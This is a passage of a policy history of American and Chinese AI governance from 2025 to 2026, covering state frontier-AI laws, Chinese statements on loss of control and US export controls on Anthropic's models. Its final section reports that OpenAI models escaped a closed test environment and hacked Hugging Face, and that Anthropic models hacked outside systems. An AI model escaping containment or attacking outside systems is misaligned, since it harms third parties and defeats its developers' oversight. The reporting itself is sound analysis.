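Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones. Sacks used the coincidence to criticize Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, approved of the revocation for a different reason. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called Biden's whole approach "fundamentally fear-based" and welcomed the new order that Trump signed within a week.

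Three weeks later, Vance told the Paris summit, the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He set out four priorities: American dominance, light regulation, no ideological bias in AI and growth that favored workers.

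Vance then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations supported, according to the Associated Press (2025). China signed it. Britain also refused, complaining that the text did too little on national security. The statement was mostly about making AI accessible and inclusive and barely addressed catastrophe, so Vance's refusal is better evidence of hostility to international rules than of his opinion about the danger.

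Vance was more open about misuse, promising in the same speech to protect American AI from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threaten Americans. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that one plausible reading of the speech was that any safety regulation should be very light, which is not the same as saying that there is nothing to regulate.

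In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had created the small federal body to test frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the center kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The government was still willing to look for catastrophic misuse, but it dropped the word "safety", which its opponents could use to demand rules.

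The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same pattern. It aimed for American dominance in AI and called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules and speeding up government purchases. It also directed the standards agency to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Officials who feared censorship in the name of safety had thus set their own conditions on what models could say, though only for those the government bought.

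The plan also acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it called for the renamed center to evaluate them. It said almost nothing about people losing control of AI. This fairly frank admission about misuse did not lead Congress to pass a frontier AI law. One likely reason is that national security risks fall to the military and the intelligence agencies, which can act without writing rules for an industry. In 2026 the administration even restricted particular models on security grounds, still without acknowledging the larger danger.

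### The fight over state laws

States can regulate AI even if Washington does not, so the administration's position depended on federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI had asked for preemption in early 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a commentary sympathetic to the idea, counted more than 781 AI bills pending in the states and warned that a patchwork of restrictive laws could give China the lead in AI. The best practical argument for preemption is that a company can comply with one strict law more cheaply than with fifty different ones.

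In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban to put states at risk of losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Many Republicans objected to the ban because it threatened state laws that protected children online or stopped AI from imitating musicians. Few senators were defending laws about catastrophic AI risk, which no state had yet enacted. Still, the lopsided vote showed that the administration could not count on Congress, including its own party, to stop states from regulating AI.

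Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," was aimed at "onerous" state laws. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, this one relied on Justice Department lawsuits and, again, on cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law the following week. In March 2026 the White House was still urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

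### Catastrophic risk in state law

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* noted that the bill would make California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk. The legislature drew on a report that Newsom had requested from a group of experts after the veto. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

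The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
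- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activities and information that is already public. It does not mention opinions, bias or misinformation, so it gives little support to the censorship objection.

The law's duties mainly concern disclosure. A large developer must publish its method for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize the results when it releases a model. Every three months it must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment of models it uses internally. This last duty covers systems the public has never seen, which China's generative AI rules exempt. But the duty to report loss of control is narrow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that result in harm. If a model escapes its developer's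 control and injures no one, the company may not have to report it, unless the model deceived the company in a way that clearly increased the danger.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger before it was amended. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version required yearly audits and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's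 definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for some causes, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
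| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Both states wrote catastrophic risk into law while the federal government refused to discuss it, so regulation did not require a federal admission. Federal silence may even have helped the states' case, since Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Newsom's own admission in 2024 led, a year later, to a law much milder than the one he had vetoed, and New York's legislators also gave up their ban and their audits. In both states, officials talked about catastrophe but adopted weaker rules than the chain would lead us to expect. A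 federal admission might still have led to more such laws, and tougher ones, as a defender of the administration could fairly argue.

### Do the laws hurt small companies?

California's law, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not taken effect, so most of the evidence concerns who must comply rather than what compliance costs. The laws are lenient toward small companies. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A startup has no duties under it unless it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If it crosses that threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue, it must publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz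 made a similar point about the earlier bill in *Guide to SB 1047*, writing that, apart from some whistleblower protections, it did not apply to anyone spending less than $100 million on training.

The laws could still affect small companies. SB 1047 counted only models that cost more than $100 million, while the enacted laws have no minimum cost. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold for at least the lighter duties. Cooley warns that firms heavily modifying someone else's frontier model should check whether the law covers them. The California legislature also said that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation, so the exemption may not last.

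Lofgren and Eshoo feared most that developers would stop sharing their models. That risk came mainly from the release ban and the liability attached to it, and neither state enacted the ban. Their concern about influence has held up better. New York gives its financial regulator broad power to add reporting requirements, and the large developers it oversees will pay a fee toward its running costs. This could lead to regulatory capture, even though the law as written favors small companies.

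The penalties are too small to slow a large company. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York amended its law to reduce the allowed fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

### The case for rules

Supporters of regulation argue that a government that refuses to acknowledge catastrophic risk is not being neutral, because it lets companies that profit from moving fast decide how much danger is acceptable. After the veto, Wiener pointed out that the companies themselves accept that the risks are real and growing, and argued that their voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

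They also doubt that the burden is heavy. The Assembly committee called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. This is a good answer to the charge that rules would cripple the industry, but it raises the question of what the rules would add. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. A legal duty would also hold companies to their commitments if they later changed their minds.

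Some advocates think the laws are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed making California's law the national rule. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. While the administration fears that acknowledging the risk would justify regulation, the group fears that Congress might acknowledge it, adopt a mild disclosure law and use that law to block every stronger state law.

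Both states' laws let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, but no such rule existed at the end of 2025.

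## 2025–July 2026: Beijing begins to name loss of control

While Washington was dropping the word "safety" in 2025, Chinese leaders began to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. The change came after DeepSeek, a little-known startup with ties to a hedge fund, released R1 in January. Chinese officials had worried about ChatGPT for two years, and they now saw that a Chinese company had nearly caught up.

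### What DeepSeek changed

Chinese leaders tightened control over technology once they felt strong, as in the Carnegie Endowment's cycle. In March regulators adopted rules that make companies label AI-generated content. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. These measures protected secrets and managed information, and did not address catastrophic risk. But they suggest that officials no longer feared that every new burden would leave Chinese companies unable to compete.

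Chinese companies and scholars also began to organize around safety. At about the time of R1's release, sixteen companies announced commitments much like those that firms worldwide had made in Seoul the year before. In February, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, prominent scholars launched a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They named it the China AI Safety and Development Association, pairing safety with development. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the launch a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

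The same success raised the economic cost of slowing down. The economy was weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. State-owned companies and indebted local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models under "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through factories, hospitals and offices. A safety rule that delayed new models would now also delay the government's growth plan. According to Carnegie, China's technological confidence and its economy were moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which made its policy unusually hard to predict.

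DeepSeek also changed what Beijing stood to gain or lose from an agreement with Washington. In 2023 Chinese officials could object that a joint halt would freeze an American lead. That objection weakened once the gap narrowed, but a halt would now deprive China of a real chance to lead. American companies also had better access to advanced chips, so they might be better placed to restart when the halt ended.

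### The three documents of 2025

On April 25, 2025, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as an unprecedented opportunity. He asked for laws and for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the government had never before applied the phrase about unprecedented risks to AI. It also called the list of systems one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document.

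Xinhua's summary does not specify what the early-warning system should warn of, and the term "loss of control" does not appear in it. The nearest phrase is a call to ensure AI's "controllability". The same Chinese word, *kekong*, has a different meaning earlier in the summary, where Xi wants "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that foreigners cannot withhold. The passage on risk is the fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks, well after an appeal to "win superiority in the field of AI".

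Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, as CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) reported. The conference published a plan for other governments the same day, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan repeated the phrase about unprecedented risks and twice asked for "controllability", but it did not mention loss of control. Its point on safety, the tenth of thirteen, asked for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats. Its language on development was more energetic, with calls for "bold experimentation and exploration", open-source communities and the removal of technology barriers. The call to remove barriers was almost certainly a complaint about export controls.

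The technical bodies under China's internet regulator, the CAC, went much further on September 15, 2025, when they released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. They wrote that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in the year since version 1.0, as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* for the state newspaper China Daily. They also described a machine that copies itself and ends up "vying with humanity for control." Version 1.0 had already listed, as an extreme possibility, an AI that became self-aware and escaped human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and the important addition in version 2.0 was countermeasures.

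*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that puts loss of control first. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". These would work on an AI system that stays where its operators put it, but would do little in the drafters' own scenario, because an operator's switch does not reach copies running on someone else's computers.

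The drafters proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data to limit the misuse of weapons knowledge. Sheehan and Singer regard the drafters' discussion as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI models inevitably absorb such knowledge in training.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience was domestic, even though both versions came with an official English translation and the stated purpose of version 1.0 was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. That makes its warnings less likely to be mostly diplomacy. The drafters released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft list of technical standards within four months, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards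 faster than the United States would.

Geopolitechs expects less. It says the government has become much more cautious about AI law since the 2023 rules, and that the internet regulator uses the yearly framework to stay influential without writing new rules. Both views fit what Sheehan heard from people involved in the process, who said that the safety issues were on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about them.

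### What the January 2026 summary left out

On January 30, 2026, Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries", including quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G, and robots with AI. The state news agency published a summary the next day, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. The summary's discussion of safety is little more than a call for officials to balance development and security and "guard against related risks".

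The speech itself was more specific. The party's theory journal, Qiushi, printed it four months later, on June 1, according to Li (2026), *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*. In the full Chinese text, Xi asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that officials are prepared for new kinds of risk. He lists technology getting out of control (*jishu shikong*) among these risks, alongside ethical failures and the misuse of data.

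Xi was speaking of all the future industries, so what he said about loss of control would apply as much to a biomanufacturing accident as to a runaway AI. Most of the speech is about winning. In the translation, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi 2026), he says that China ranks in "the world's first tier" in these industries and asks for "extraordinary measures" to overcome its dependence on foreign technology. Still, he did mention loss of control, and outsiders who relied on the summary in February would have thought he hadn't.

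The phrase had become more pressing by the time the speech appeared in print, because Anthropic had begun briefing officials in spring 2026 on Mythos, a model with alarming skill at cyberattacks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan reported hearing from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials treated Mythos as one more cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others seemed "pretty shook". Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, were also alarmed. In a May essay summarized in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, they cited Mythos and warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, information, financial and social crises.

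### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on July 17, 2026. The official English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), makes four "observations": on openness and innovation, security, respect for different civilizations, and global governance. Xi calls AI "a new engine of world economic growth" in the first observation and asks countries to "strengthen risk-awareness" only in the second, an order that puts economic growth ahead of safety.

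Xi mentions loss of control near the end, after the four observations and a list of gifts to developing countries. Because AI is advancing "at a staggering speed", Xi says, its development must be for good. Oversight must be precise and effective, and governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi does not define the term, describe what would happen if the measures failed, or name who should take them. The wording implies that measures already exist and only need improvement, so a listener could accept it without concluding that anyone should slow down.

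Specialists paid more attention to a phrase from the second observation, "inherent and secondary risks". Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina, sees it as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of the models themselves. The framework suggests a less dramatic interpretation. It divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, and "derivative" and "secondary" translate the same Chinese word, *yansheng*. Inherent risks are technical weaknesses, such as biased training data or a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. Version 1.0 classed the self-aware machine as a derivative risk, along with job losses and the electricity consumption of data centers. If Xi's speechwriters took the terms from the framework, which seems likely, a machine that escapes control is one of the "secondary" risks. The label describes where the danger comes from rather than how large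 it is, so it does little to single out catastrophe.

Xi then repeated, almost word for word, his April 2025 call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added that AI must always be under human control. In the next sentence, he said countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not put one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but he was obviously criticizing its chip controls.

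Xi put this complaint in the paragraph on safety, which let him endorse human control while rejecting the main American policy justified by AI security. Chinese scholars had already made similar arguments. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that the two countries should cooperate on problems such as loss of control in autonomous systems, but insisted that AI security must not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

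Xi was warmer about open-source AI, calling on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the endorsement mattered because some observers had doubted that Chinese companies would keep giving away their best models, since training them is expensive and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. But Schaefer sees a once-in-a-generation chance for China to make the rest of the world dependent on its technology while America offers no cheap, open alternative.

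Beijing's two aims conflict most directly over open source. No government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so an emergency response system could do little. The framework warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its remedy was a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In Shanghai, Xi did not mention the problem.

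### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among them, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Beijing had taken a year to turn Li Qiang's proposal into an intergovernmental body. Xi described the organization as China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

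The new body gives Beijing a place to discuss AI rules where Washington has no seat. Schaefer calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led institutions and a way to steer developing countries toward Chinese AI. The offer could appeal to them because they cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not write. But China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have had little success, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of members before taking this one seriously.

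Xi's promises to developing countries all concerned development. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, open AI application centers with six regional groups, and let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He made no comparable offer to test models for dangerous abilities or to help other governments do so. An organization created to spread AI could take up loss of control later, but as of July 2026 its founders had not given it that job.

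### Three explanations for the new language

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, thinks Beijing is worried enough to cooperate. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements and prominently features Xi's sentence on loss of control. But its quotation omits words about developing AI for good and governing it precisely. In MIRI's version, AI is advancing at a staggering speed and so "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the full passage, loss of control is the last item in a list rather than the conclusion Xi draws from AI's speed.

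The way the phrase entered official language is better evidence of real concern. If Beijing had adopted it mainly to impress foreigners, it should have appeared in the July 2025 plan, which was written for them, but it did not. It appeared in technical guidance meant mostly for Chinese regulators and companies, and then in a speech to the Politburo that the public could not read for four months. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group adds that Xi gave AI safety more substantial attention at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. So somebody in the system takes the danger seriously, although none of this proves that Xi does.

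Lu also makes the strongest case that Beijing wants global leadership. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Once those models approached the frontier, foreign buyers and governments began to matter more, and a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares the world's concerns. A Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), presented the speech in similar terms. The desire for leadership explains why Xi chose that stage and that week, but it doesn't explain the Politburo speech in January.

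Political control is a third motive. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A party that monopolizes power is threatened both by AI that nobody controls and by AI that somebody else controls, and *shikong* covers either. Sheehan also expects the party to handle AI as he says it handled the internet, first controlling what people could say, then harnessing the technology for growth, and only then dealing with its wider social effects. He thinks AI has reached the start of that last stage, and cites an April 2026 regulation on humanlike AI companions that addresses addiction and the effects on children.

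Censorship cannot fully explain the framework, because some parts of it, such as the circuit breakers and the removal of weapons data from training sets, have little to do with political control. But it probably explains why the phrase "loss of control" was easy to adopt, since the party already talked about control constantly and did not need to borrow a foreign theory of rogue machines.

Beijing has been slower to acknowledge the risk of misuse, and for different reasons. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that American officials quickly think of terrorists with bioweapons because America feels besieged by foreign terrorists, and China does not. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on Biden's National Security Council, disagreed. He said he could think of no regime more given to planning for catastrophe than the party under Xi. He thought officials had assumed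 that AI did not add much to the danger, and that this assumption might be changing. Gewirtz's explanation is more hopeful for those who want Beijing to say more, because better evidence could change that assumption.

### Naming the risk without slowing down

By July 2026 Xi had named loss of control as a risk of AI but had not said it could be catastrophic. The framework used stronger wording but is not binding.

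The companies' behavior had changed less than the language. In May 2026 Sheehan said that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of their American rivals. He argued that Chinese companies spend so much effort complying with existing rules that they do little voluntary safety testing, while American companies have had few legal duties and so more room to volunteer. If he is right, Beijing's content controls have made it harder to control other risks from AI. Officials began to address the problem early in 2026, when they set up a working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and one of the more safety-minded figures in Chinese AI.

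Xi could name the risk without giving up the development-first policy because his speech did not suggest that addressing it would require any sacrifice. He said "this fine steed of AI" should gallop "with both speed and stability", which implied that China would never have to choose between them. Lu noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and the framework was written in the hope that standards and testing would make heavier rules unnecessary.

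Beijing may soon have to make the choice. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models, but she cannot tell whether officials feared dangerous AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Limits adopted for safety would be the first sign that Beijing was willing to give something up to act on what Xi had said.

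## January–August 2026: American controls without acknowledgment

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two American models off the market and delayed the general release of a third. Officials cited exports, hacking and national security as reasons, and none of their published explanations mentioned catastrophe. Xi, meanwhile, was naming loss of control as a danger but had not held back any model.

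### The June order

The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Such a tool can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve drugs before companies can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Trump pulled it on May 21, reportedly because he thought it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On June 2 he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

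Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

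Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised to work "hand-in-hand" with industry rather than follow Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just for excelling at designing pathogens or deceiving its developers.

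The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes making systems share human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack. Trump came closest to addressing control three days later, in a memorandum telling the national security agencies that the AI systems they adopt should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He promised human control over the government's own tools, but not over the companies' models.

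Observers disagreed about how much the order would change. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate", which put it at odds with most voters before the midterm elections. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that a government test for dangerous abilities laid the groundwork a mandatory system would need. Ten days later, the administration imposed a mandatory control anyway, under a different law.

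### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a weaker version sold to the public, without a license from his department. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

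Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the only technique it knew of amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and rival models could find them too.

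Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence to contradict the company. Some observers suspected a grudge. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that began when the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration was probably punishing a company it disliked. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the administration, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

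The Commerce Department could act alone because a 2018 export control law lets it privately inform a company that a particular export needs a license. It had often done this with chips for China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick also relied on a rule against technology reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm finds some factual basis for that worry, given the models' reported abilities, but says that requiring a license for every foreigner in the world on those grounds was unprecedented.

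Lutnick's letter also counted use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On June 26 Lutnick let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he referred to "diversion risks", the export control term for goods reaching the wrong hands. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to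 restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. The government did not publish the list, and other organizations had no way to apply. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

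This episode weakens the theory that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took it to show that Anthropic had not been singled out. The administration had restrained two competing companies within two weeks, one by legal order and the other by request.

The June order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for future releases. They met the deadline, but the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). After a White House meeting with technology companies on August 4, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI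 Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) cited sources who said officials might add them later.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the freedom of information law and sued four government offices on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complained that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By mid-October outsiders still could not say which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*.

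### Licensing in practice

Trump's order explicitly rejected a licensing system for AI models, in which companies would need permission before selling them, yet analysts across the political spectrum concluded that he had created one. Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that nobody knew the requirements for a license, apparently not even the administration.

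The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case from the left, arguing that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, without clear authority from Congress. It argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen the government take a rival's products off the market. The think tank concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same secret power to favor a political ally's company or to demand changes in what a model may say.

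The evidence of compulsion is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. From June 12 to June 30, Anthropic needed a license and faced penalties for going without one. OpenAI received a request, and the claim that it had no real choice rests on a reasonable inference about how its executives read the Anthropic case. Outsiders have no way to check whether later developers faced similar pressure under the August framework.

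The system also lacks the clear requirements and right of appeal that make ordinary licensing, like that for drugs, tolerable to companies. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the administration's earlier attitude to the risks. "Because there has been some dismissiveness of the risks, there's been no preparatory work," he said, and nobody had hired the experts the job required. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan served the other party, but his explanation fits what happened. The government pulled two widely used models and then spent more than two weeks in talks about how to restore them.

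Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) disputes that Trump had changed course, describing the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking. Trump's own words support this. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reported. On that view, he can hate AI regulation and still block an AI model without contradiction, because he opposes rules that bind the president as well as the companies.

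### The July incidents

The June controls dealt with what customers might do with a model, but the July incidents involved models that companies were still testing. OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Anthropic also disclosed that internal models had hacked outside systems. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

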